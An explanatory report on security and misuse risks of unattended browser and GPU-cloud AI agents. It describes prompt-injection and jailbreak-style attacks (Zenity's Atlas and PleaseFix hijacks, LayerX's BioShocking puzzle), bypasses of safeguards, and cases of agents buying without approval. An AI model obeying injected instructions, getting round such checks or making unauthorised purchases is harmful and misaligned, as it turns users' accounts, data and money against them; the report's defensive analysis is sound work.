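# AI agents with unattended access to browsers and rented GPUs: security and misuse risks

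## What an agent can do with a browser and a cloud account

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, so that the model can choose the next one. Since 2025 the large AI companies have offered agents that work inside a person's web browser, on sites where that person is already signed in. Programmers have also connected agents to GPU clouds, which rent out the graphics processors (GPUs) that people use to train and run AI models. Either kind can run unattended, meaning that no person reviews its actions before they take effect. Most of the security problems arise because an unattended agent can send messages, spend money and start machines in somebody else's name.

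By itself, a language model only produces text. Suppose an operator (the person or organisation that starts the agent, gives it access and pays its bills) writes "Find the March invoice and download it." The agent's software sends the model this instruction and a list of actions it can request. The model returns a request to open the billing page. The software opens the page and sends back its contents. With the instruction, its earlier request and the page contents as input, the model then requests a click on the link marked "March". This continues until the model reports that it has finished, the software reaches a limit, or a person stops it.

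The model can act on the outside world only through the software around it, which can refuse its requests. But everything the model reads arrives in one stream of input, including both the operator's instructions and web pages written by strangers. This allows prompt injection, in which someone puts text in a web page to get the agent to follow it as an instruction.

### Inside a logged-in browser

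A browser agent must be able to see a page and act on it. OpenAI's Operator, an early example, received screenshots and responded with cursor movements and keystrokes, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). Browser extensions can also read a page's text directly. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes one permission that lets the agent read text on web pages and another, which Chrome calls "debugger", that lets it click, type and take screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the permissions for its coding agent Codex include the right to "read and change all your data on all websites".

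The agent's power comes mostly from the logged-in session. When a person signs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site checks the cookie instead of asking for the password again, so whoever controls the browser can act as the account holder. An agent can read that person's mail and answer it without learning the password.

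Companies have worked to keep passwords away from the model. In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, gained a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the user types the password into a form the model cannot see, and the browser stores only the cookies. This protects the password but does very little to limit what the agent does after signing in, because the cookie is enough to use the account. When OpenAI retired its Atlas web browser, its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told administrators to remind people that cookie and session files are sensitive data.

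OpenAI's Atlas browser stopped working on August 9, 2026, and the company has since moved its functions into ChatGPT and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. On October 15, OpenAI gave the extension control of open tabs. According to Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension can only read tabs in Chat mode, but in Work mode it can fill in forms, send messages and download files. OpenAI advertised the update for all ChatGPT plans, though Rijo found it unclear whether every plan includes tab control. Google's equivalent, auto browse, is available to paying subscribers in the United States and India, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features*. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans.

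How far these products run unattended depends a good deal on their settings. Codex asks before using each new website unless the user has allowed all websites. ChatGPT's cloud browser also asks by default, and it requires separate confirmation for consequential actions. The Claude in Chrome side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which the agent works continuously, reviews each action for safety, and stops when it judges that something needs the user's approval. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent aims to ask before sending communications or submitting forms, and it may hand the final step of a payment to the user.

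Operators usually have to choose to run a browser agent fully unattended, but the companies plainly expect people to leave agents working on their own. Anthropic lets users schedule browser tasks by the day, week or month. Google's agent Gemini Spark can move a task to a remote browser if the user shuts the laptop, although it has to wait there whenever a site asks it to sign in. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its cookies, so it can continue on a signed-in site while the user's computer is off.

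### On a rented machine

An agent can often rent GPUs from a cloud without a web page or checkout button. It holds a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account. For a GPU cloud this is usually an API key, a long string that software attaches to each request. The agent requests a machine with a certain type of GPU, and the cloud starts the machine and begins to charge for it. The agent then sends over a program and its data, reads the output, and shuts the machine down when it has what it needs. The cloud charges for an ordinary rented machine until it is shut down, even when the processor is idle, and the total is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and the hourly price per GPU.

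Several cloud companies now publish "skills", written instructions that teach an agent to use their service. Runpod's *Agent skills for AI coding tools* covers Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents. With a single API key, an agent can create and stop machines, check the account balance and manage billing. SkyPilot's *Agent Skills* lets an agent do similar work across many clouds and compare their prices. On Modal, another GPU cloud, an agent can go from one GPU to eight by changing one parameter in its code.

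An agent with a browser may also be able to rent a GPU. In January 2025 OpenAI tested whether Operator could reach the last step of the payment flow on a GPU rental website. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 8 of 10 with more detailed prompts. It failed every attempt at a separate task, loading and running a small language model, partly because it kept misreading long strings of characters in its screenshots. Operator was an early model, and coding agents that work through text commands don't have this difficulty. By 2026 such agents were running whole research projects on rented hardware.

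### One night on 16 GPUs

The best-described case is a run published in 2026 by SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for launching jobs on clouds. The run built on *autoresearch*, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that gives a coding agent a short program for training a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks one score, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before (lower is better). If the score improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. The agent is not allowed to change the file that computes the score.

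On one GPU this yields about ten experiments an hour, and the agent spends most of its time waiting. To remove the wait, SkyPilot's staff gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to two groups of machines, asked it to stick to 16 GPUs, and let it run overnight. In the instructions SkyPilot has published for such runs, which set a smaller limit of four machines, the agent picks an untried idea, copies the code to a separate folder, edits it, submits the job and moves straight on to the next idea. It treats any job that takes longer than ten minutes as a failure, and it shuts down idle machines. The instructions also tell it to "NEVER STOP" and not to pause to ask the human whether to continue.

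Over eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and the score fell from 1.003 to 0.974. The first 200 or so experiments tuned settings such as batch size and learning rate and brought the score down to 0.981. The agent then tried six model widths at once, saw that wider was better, and spent the following hours tuning the wide version. SkyPilot describes the change of width as worth more than all the earlier tuning combined. Its own table seems to contradict this, since it shows a drop of 0.022 in the first phase and 0.004 in the second.

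Thirteen of the agent's machines had H100 processors and three had the faster H200, but nobody had told the agent that they differed. It noticed that identical settings scored better on three machines and worked out that an H200 fits about 9% more training steps into five minutes. It then began to screen ideas on the H100s and send the best two or three to the H200s for confirmation. A human researcher might have set things up that way from the start, but the agent made the decision alone, and it also chose every experiment and what to keep.

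SkyPilot estimates the cost at only about $300 for the GPUs and $9 in language model fees. The GPU estimate assumes typical prices of $2 an hour for an H100 and $2.30 for an H200. That gives 13 × 8 × $2 = $208 plus 3 × 8 × $2.30 = $55, or about $263, which SkyPilot rounds up to $300.

Operators have good reason to let an agent submit experiments without approval. Spread over eight hours, 910 submissions come to one every 32 seconds. A person who had to approve each of them would have been up all night and would probably have soon stopped reading the requests. SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have taken about 72 hours to reach the score that sixteen reached in eight. That estimate comes from a simulation, and SkyPilot was advertising its own tool. But whatever the exact ratio, the speed came from running many experiments at once, and a human check on each would have undone it.

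### When nobody is watching

Without a reviewer, the agent takes many more actions per hour, and a mistake can go on for longer before anyone sees it. Modal described a run in which one of its employees gave Claude Code a public challenge, to fit a language model into 16 megabytes, and went to sleep. Fifteen hours later, the agent had run 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

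In the middle of the night, the agent got stuck on the step that compresses the model. The step was running on a CPU and took more than 45 minutes, so the job hit its time limit. The agent raised the limit to 60 minutes, then 90, then two hours, but every attempt timed out. The failed attempts took five and a half hours and more than 60 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the whole run. Then the agent rewrote the step to run on a GPU, and the next experiment finished in 52 minutes. An engineer watching the run would probably have stepped in after the second failure. At SkyPilot's assumed price of $2 an hour, the failed attempts would have cost more than $120. That is a minor loss, but the same behavior on a larger allocation would be expensive, and the operator would have learned of it only in the morning, or later if the cloud's billing data lagged.

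Agents also differ in whether they stop when further experiments yield little. Modal's agent released its machines and ended the run when its results leveled off. SkyPilot's agent kept submitting experiments, as its instructions required, although each of the last 200 or so improved the score by less than 0.0001.

Errors in these research loops are easy to undo. When Red Hat left an agent alone with the same autoresearch project for 24 hours, it ran 198 experiments and kept 29. The other 169 took a few minutes of computing each, and the agent reverted the code. Errors in a browser can be harder to undo because other people see what happens there. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food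 order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Today's models should do better, but they also get more to do. Google's most expensive plan allows up to 200 browser tasks a day. Even if the rate of lasting errors were a tenth of Operator's five in 100, an agent doing 200 tasks a day would make one such error a day on average.

OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before finalising a purchase or sending an email, which OpenAI estimated cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Both measures require the user to be at the screen. When OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman said of the browser's agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to" (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). Google's help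 page is more cautious, describing monitoring as the most important protection and making the user responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's document on Operator sorts the risks by who or what is at fault: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be hostile. The same division works for GPU clouds if the categories are slightly broader. Harm can come from the agent's own errors or initiative, from outsiders who manipulate it, or from a user who intends the harm. The first category includes initiative because an agent can do damage without misunderstanding anything. The agent in SkyPilot's run reorganised its use of the hardware without being asked, and the change helped, but another agent could do something unasked that its operator would never have allowed.

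Agent mistakes, instructions planted by strangers, and deliberate misuse by users all work through the same access. A request to a GPU cloud for eight H100s overnight may come from an agent doing legitimate research, or from one that misread its instructions and needed only a single processor. The agent may also be following a sentence that a stranger hid in a web page, or working for a user who wants the machines for fraud. In each case the cloud receives the same request with the same valid key. Similarly, when an agent presses "Send" in a logged-in session, the website can check the cookie but can't tell from it who decided to send the message.

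Removing the ability would prevent all three kinds of harm, but also the useful work. Narrower defences tend to work against one source of harm but miss another. A confirmation prompt lets users catch many honest mistakes, but it stops a manipulated agent only if the user notices something wrong, and it doesn't stop malicious users, who will approve the action. Training the model to refuse harmful tasks is meant to stop malicious users, but does little to prevent mistakes such as ordering the wrong groceries.

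The categories overlap. OpenAI lists hostile websites as a separate source but later describes prompt injection as a kind of model mistake. Both descriptions are fair because an outsider writes the injected text, and the attack works only if the model wrongly obeys it.

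## How a web page can redirect a browser agent

An attacker can use prompt injection to take over a browser agent without access to the user's password or computer. The injected text can be in a web page, a comment, an email or a calendar invitation, and an agent that follows it acts in the user's logged-in accounts.

### From a comment to a contact list

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, used prompt injection to make OpenAI's Atlas browser send phishing messages, some months before OpenAI retired the browser. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attack. The user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. Atlas opens the post, and its software passes the page's contents to the model, including the comments, one of which the attacker wrote. That comment leads the agent to a second page. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers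 Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, this page poses as a newsletter sign-up form, so the agent still seems to be doing its job.

The second page also contains hidden instructions. They enter the model's context (all the text it uses to choose its next action) alongside the user's request. The model treats them as further steps of the same task and outputs a command to open WhatsApp Web, which loads with the user's account. The agent then reads the contact list and sends a phishing message to everyone on it.

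WhatsApp received ordinary messages from a browser with a valid cookie. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* points out that the researchers did not exploit a flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption.

Zenity calls the underlying confusion "intent collision", in which the model merges the user's legitimate request with the attacker's. An agent that ignored every instruction it found on a page would be close to useless, because a real sign-up form, for example, may tell visitors to enter an address, wait for an email and click the link in it. The model has to work out which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

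Databases used to have a similar weakness, which programmers dealt with by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can label page text as untrusted and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but the model may still sometimes follow them.

### Why an agent weakens the same-origin policy

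One of a browser's main protections against hostile pages is the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading or changing what the browser holds for another. (Strictly, an origin is a combination of protocol, domain name and port, but for most purposes it is a website.) If a user has a bank open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code cannot read the account balance or the bank's cookies. The rule also applies within a single page. Many pages contain frames, which show content from another site, often an advertisement, and code in the advertisement cannot read the page around it.

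A browser agent can read both a bank's page and an attacker's page because the user can, and it can often type into either. The browser still blocks the attacker's code from reaching the bank. But text from the bank's page can now pass through the model's context into a form on the attacker's page, and the browser allows this because it treats the agent's typing as the user's.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven products handled this in January and February 2026. They built pages about a fictional Alice and put a different animal in each page, frame and tab. If the main page said that Alice liked cats and a frame from another site said that she liked horses, an agent that answered "cats and horses" had read across the boundary between the sites. When an agent did not do something, the researchers repeated the attempt at least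 three times in fresh chats.

| Product | Reads frames from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse |
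| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Embedded frames were the main gap. Only Copilot read other sites' tabs without asking, but it could not type into a page. That makes data theft harder, because the agent also needs a way to send out what it has read. Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could both read across sites and type.

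The researchers demonstrated the full attack on Atlas. The user visits a page that contains a frame from another site and asks the agent for a summary. The agent follows injected instructions to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it in a form on the page, which automatically submits it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame stealing data from the page around it. The researchers worry more about this version because sensitive sites usually refuse to load inside other sites' pages, but many pages carry advertisements in frames.

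For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers showed only that the preconditions for an attack existed. They found no working injection for these products, but they did not try to develop a sophisticated one. When the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions, Atlas did so and the other three refused. OpenAI declined the report on Atlas because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The test did use a simplified injection, but OpenAI's response rather misses the argument that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Previously, the browser enforced that policy regardless of what the page said.

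Claude's extension could also run its own code inside any page or frame. Both Claude and Atlas's agent mode read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Atlas, Gemini and Comet carried information from earlier pages into later chats, which allows an attack that needs no injection. A phishing site might give a false phone number for the user's bank, and the agent might repeat it weeks later when the user asks for the number. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

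*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives much the same diagnosis. The firm demonstrated data theft on products it did not name, and attributed the root cause to companies adding agents to browsers without enough isolation between the agent and the user's accounts.

### PleaseFix and BioShocking

Roesner and Kohlbrenner left open whether anyone could find working injections for the better-defended products. Zenity answered this question at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 with PleaseFix, a family of attacks that worked on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. In each case, the victim had only given the agent an ordinary task or left ordinary content for it to read.

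Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an attack on Claude that began with a single malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. The agent sent the contents of the mailbox to the attacker, shared the victim's entire Google Drive, and helped the attacker take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude itself. Access to email made the takeovers possible because the attacker could request a sign-in code or a password reset, and the hijacked agent could watch the inbox for the message and pass on the code. The attack worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

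On Comet, an attacker could redirect the agent with a calendar invitation. When the user asked the agent to accept it, the agent also read files on the user's computer and gave the attacker the vault of an unlocked 1Password password manager. Zenity also found a way to plant false entries in a browser's history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. As a result, Gemini deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, Edge leaked the full browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. In other demonstrations, Comet and Gemini reached developer tools running on the victim's machine and gave the attacker control of the machine. Atlas also placed an Amazon order for the attacker, with some help from Amazon's own assistant.

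The vendors disagreed about whether these were faults. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity bypassed the block twice. Anthropic received the Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative", which in bug reporting usually means that a company has noted the report without promising a fix. SecurityWeek reported in August that the flaws in Claude and Atlas remained unpatched. OpenAI disputes this for Atlas, telling reporters that it deployed an update earlier in 2026 and that the protections extend to the browser functions of the new ChatGPT app. Both accounts may be partly right, because an update can block the route that Zenity demonstrated without removing the underlying weakness. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* adds that some vendors issued patches and others called the behavior intended, but it doesn't name the vendors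 in each group.

Zenity has an interest in alarming people, since it announced $125 million of new funding alongside the research in its summary of the conference. The demonstrations also don't show how often the attacks succeed, because the researchers could presumably retry until something worked. They do show that a determined attacker could get through the defences of five major products, and that the damage could reach every account in the browser. According to The Indian Express, the researchers found Atlas the best protected of the products they examined.

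LayerX, another security company, tried to get agents to abandon their safety training. It built a web page with a puzzle, themed on the video game *BioShock*, that rewarded wrong answers. It asked six agents to solve the puzzle: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The agents worked out that the usual rules did not apply. The last step was to copy login credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub, and all six did so. The test was controlled, and the credentials were a harmless text file.

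LayerX reported this to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeats LayerX's account, so LayerX is the only source for these outcomes.

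BioShocking requires more from the victim than a poisoned email does, because the user has to visit the attacker's page and tell the agent to play. But it exposes a weakness in relying on a model to refuse harmful actions. The model's decision about what is harmful depends on its context, part of which the attacker writes.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Anthropic has published the most figures for browser agents. When it previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases with the agent acting on its own, and 11.2% with added safeguards. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison, a prominent critic of such products, argued that 11.2% was still catastrophic and doubted that anyone could build such an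 extension safely.

The models and safeguards in that preview are long out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic tested four newer configurations with an automated attacker that tries and combines injection techniques known to work, allowing it 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. With the improved safeguards, the rates for three other Claude models were between 1.9% and 2.4%.

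The 1.4% rate is per attempt, so with 100 attempts in each environment, it amounts to more than one successful attack per environment on average. The successes may have clustered in a few vulnerable environments, but the published chart doesn't show whether they did.

For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards* reports a hijack rate of 31.5% before safeguards and about 1% after. The tests differed, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that the newer model was four times easier to attack. According to VentureBeat, the browser evaluation for Opus 4.8 used 129 environments, while the sample sizes from November 2025 imply about 20 to 30. The gap between 31.5% and 1% is more informative because it shows how heavily this product depends on protections outside the model.

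Anthropic's July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results with safeguards included unless it specifies otherwise, so the zero probably applies to the model with those safeguards. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). They are not a random sample, because future attackers will use methods that were not in the test. In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

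Other developers publish much less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in spring 2026. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, from known attacks on connectors, the links between its model and outside services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta pointed to AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks. None of the three reported how often injection attacks on a browser agent succeed, so a buyer could not compare Claude's browser agent with its rivals on this point. Anthropic tends to get the alarming headlines partly because it publishes its numbers.

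### What a small rate adds up to

An unattended agent may read hundreds of pages in a day, and one bad page can be enough. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p when the agent reads a hostile page, and that a share q of all pages is hostile. Then any given page hijacks the agent with probability pq. The agent gets through n pages unharmed with probability (1 − pq)^n, provided the pages are independent of one another, and the chance of at least one successful attack is

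1 − (1 − pq)^n.

If each hostile page has a 0.5% chance of hijacking an agent, half of ThreatCluster's figure for the protected Opus 4.8, an agent that reads 200 hostile pages has a chance of 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, of being hijacked at least once. If only one page in a hundred is hostile, the chance over 200 pages falls to about 1%. But an agent that reads 200 pages a day at that rate has about a 26% chance of being hijacked at least once in a 30-day month.

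When the result is small, it is close to n × p × q, so halving the share of hostile pages protects the user about as well as halving the attack success rate. The share depends mostly on the task. An agent that works only on its company's internal site should encounter very few hostile pages, but one that reads email may encounter as many hostile messages as an attacker chooses to send, since anyone can write to the address.

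Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't need any particular victim. If 10,000 agents read one planted comment and the attack works 0.5% of the time, the attacker can expect about 50 hijacked sessions.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but the evidence is against this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The departure from independence was even larger for an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and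 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

A likely explanation is that some situations are easy to attack and others hard. Attackers break the easy ones early, and further attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. The formula therefore overstates the risk from blind repetition.

A 0.5% success rate may badly understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. Anyone can subscribe to the same product, try variations on a private account, and publish only the version that works. That version's success rate may be far above 0.5%, and will stay there until the developer notices. Agents built on the same model and safeguards also share the same weaknesses, so their failures are correlated. An average over old attacks is a poor guide to a new attack developed for the current version. Anthropic's automated attacker does adapt within its 100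 attempts, but the company says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

### Defences and their gaps

Developers first try to train the model to resist injected instructions. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards the model when it recognises them and refuses to comply. This defence applies on every site and does not interrupt the user. In the November 2025 test, injections succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, compared with 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training is least effective when the attacker misleads the model about its situation, as LayerX did with its puzzle.

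Classifiers, which are programs trained to spot likely injections, add a check outside the main model. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context for threats such as hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When they flag something, the system steers the model away from complying. Better classifiers and a better response to their warnings account for much of the fall from 7.6% to 1.4%. Classifiers can still miss an unfamiliar attack, and an attacker with a subscription can test attacks against both the classifiers and the model.

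Site restrictions can work even when an attack goes unrecognised. Anthropic has blocked its extension from some sensitive categories, such as banking, and lets users grant or withdraw access site by site. Google has described a system that limits its agent to sites related to the task. If the software had blocked WhatsApp during a newsletter sign-up, Zenity's attack would have failed even with the model fully deceived. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google's system determines which sites are related, or how reliably it does so when given hostile input. Restrictions also can't protect a site that the task requires. An agent that summarises email needs access to the mailbox, and in Zenity's attack on Claude, that access made the rest of the attack possible.

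Fixed barriers can also fail. Zenity reports that, besides the file block in Comet, it quickly got past blocks in Gemini and Edge meant to keep agents away from programs on the user's machine. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described a flaw, since patched, that let crafted content bypass Lockdown Mode's restrictions and extract chat data. Still, a developer can find and fix a flaw in a fixed rule, while it is much harder to know what flaws remain in a model's judgment. Zenity therefore argues for fixed barriers over letting the model decide what is safe.

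Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions gives them a chance to notice that an agent told to summarise email is about to share a Drive folder. Confirmation stopped many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injections, and LayerX thinks its own attack would have failed if the agent had asked before copying anything from GitHub. But the software has to recognise the action as sensitive, and the PleaseFix attack on Claude succeeded in the mode that asks first. Users also tire of answering prompts, and an unattended agent has no user there to answer them. When Anthropic previewed its extension in 2025, it required confirmation for risky actions by default and advised against letting the agent run alone. The extension's side panel now starts in a mode that approves most actions automatically.

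A separate browser profile, with its own cookies, history and extensions, limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. If the profile is signed in only to the accounts that the task needs, a hijacked agent can't use the others. Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, advises users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to take away anything it doesn't need. Notebookcheck advises keeping the main mailbox, GitHub and cloud services out of an AI browser. A profile with no extra accounts or extensions would have kept the attacker away from the 1Password vault and from password-reset emails. But a separate profile doesn't protect the accounts that are signed in to it, and many people want a browser agent specifically to handle their main mailbox.

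Even with all these layers, the companies do not claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic wrote a month earlier that it was "far from a solved problem" and that a 1% attack success rate still meant meaningful risk. Opus 5's results are the best reason so far to think that both companies were too pessimistic. But training and classifiers only make attacks less likely to succeed, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that a model whose behavior varies from run to run cannot give the guarantees that a browser's architecture can.

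One proposed defense is to isolate the agent site by site, track where each piece of information came from, and restrict what may pass between sites. But people often use browser agents to move information between sites, for example to copy a flight time from an airline's page into a calendar. A rule that allows this has to distinguish the flight time from a stolen sign-in code.

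## Purchases the user did not approve

An agent can spend money against its user's wishes even if no attacker has hijacked it. It may misread the request, choose badly, or pay when it should have asked first. Sellers can also mislead it with ordinary sales tricks, without injecting instructions.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In the best-known case, in February 2025, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and signed in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them. In his column, which the NZ Herald republished, he writes that he didn't think about the credit cards he had saved with those services.

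Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, with a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 for service and 25 cents for a bag. The total, $31.43, matches the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

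Fowler had asked only for a search. But shops often add their fees at checkout, so an agent that compares delivered prices has to go through most of the steps of a purchase, and the last click places the order. Operator also chose eggs at more than double the first price and paid extra for priority. Without asking Fowler, it then charged a card he had forgotten it could use.

OpenAI's safeguards required Operator to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. The company admitted the mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Fowler lost little money, but without the confirmation, his only warning came from his card company after the payment.

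### From the request to the checkout

People leave a lot out of shopping requests. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper from a law firm and the Consumer Bankers Association, gives the example of a consumer who asks for five apples and gets five pounds of them. Standing instructions are even vaguer. "Keep me stocked" does not specify a maximum price, which shops to trust, or whether the agent may buy non-returnable items.

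Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, measured how far agents exceed what people would allow. Fifteen people played the shopper in clothing and hotel cases and decided whether the agent should leave the item alone, ask first, or buy automatically. Even when the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and the shop accepted returns, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. The researchers then gave the cases to 16 models. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models still bought the item between 39% and 87% of the time.

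The models had often noticed the problem. In a related test, in 60% of purchases made on weak product information, the model had marked that information as missing or conflicting. The prompt encouraged buying by describing a user who did not want to be interrupted unless necessary, and the fifteen people often disagreed with one another. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any commercial product. But anyone who leaves an agent unattended is giving it roughly the same instruction not to interrupt unless necessary.

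The order in which an agent receives offers can matter more than their quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Giving the agents 100 search results instead of three also reduced the benefit to customers, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

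Some of the businesses wrote dishonest descriptions that claimed Michelin recognition, invented happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or included injected instructions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-4o or either of two small open models was the buyer, injected instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small models. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now, but false advertising can clearly redirect an agent's money.

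A dishonest page can also misdirect an agent, as a fraudster might do to bring a buyer to a fake shop. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, gave five agents 45 tasks in a test shop and altered its pages while they worked. In one version, the researchers changed the link that the agent needed next so that it led elsewhere. The change did not show on screen, but it appeared in the text description of the page that the agents also received. All five agents followed the link every time when given a general warning about untrustworthy websites. Explicit rules against leaving the site helped only GPT-4o, which still followed the link 84% of the time.

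At checkout, the researchers slipped an unrequested item, such as a donation, into the cart, or raised the total to 120% of the correct sum. With only the general warning, every agent that reached this point accepted the manipulated cart or total every time. The researchers then told the agents to check that the cart held only requested items and that the total added up:

| Agent | Proceeded with an unrequested item | Proceeded with an inflated total |
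|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 26% | 83% |

The rules worked much better against added cart items than against inflated totals. GPT-5.1 caught inflated totals more often when they were 1.5 or 2 times the correct sum, so a dishonest shop is more likely to get away with a modest overcharge. But with the cart check, GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of the tasks with an added item, down from 53%, apparently because it usually gave up instead of removing the item.

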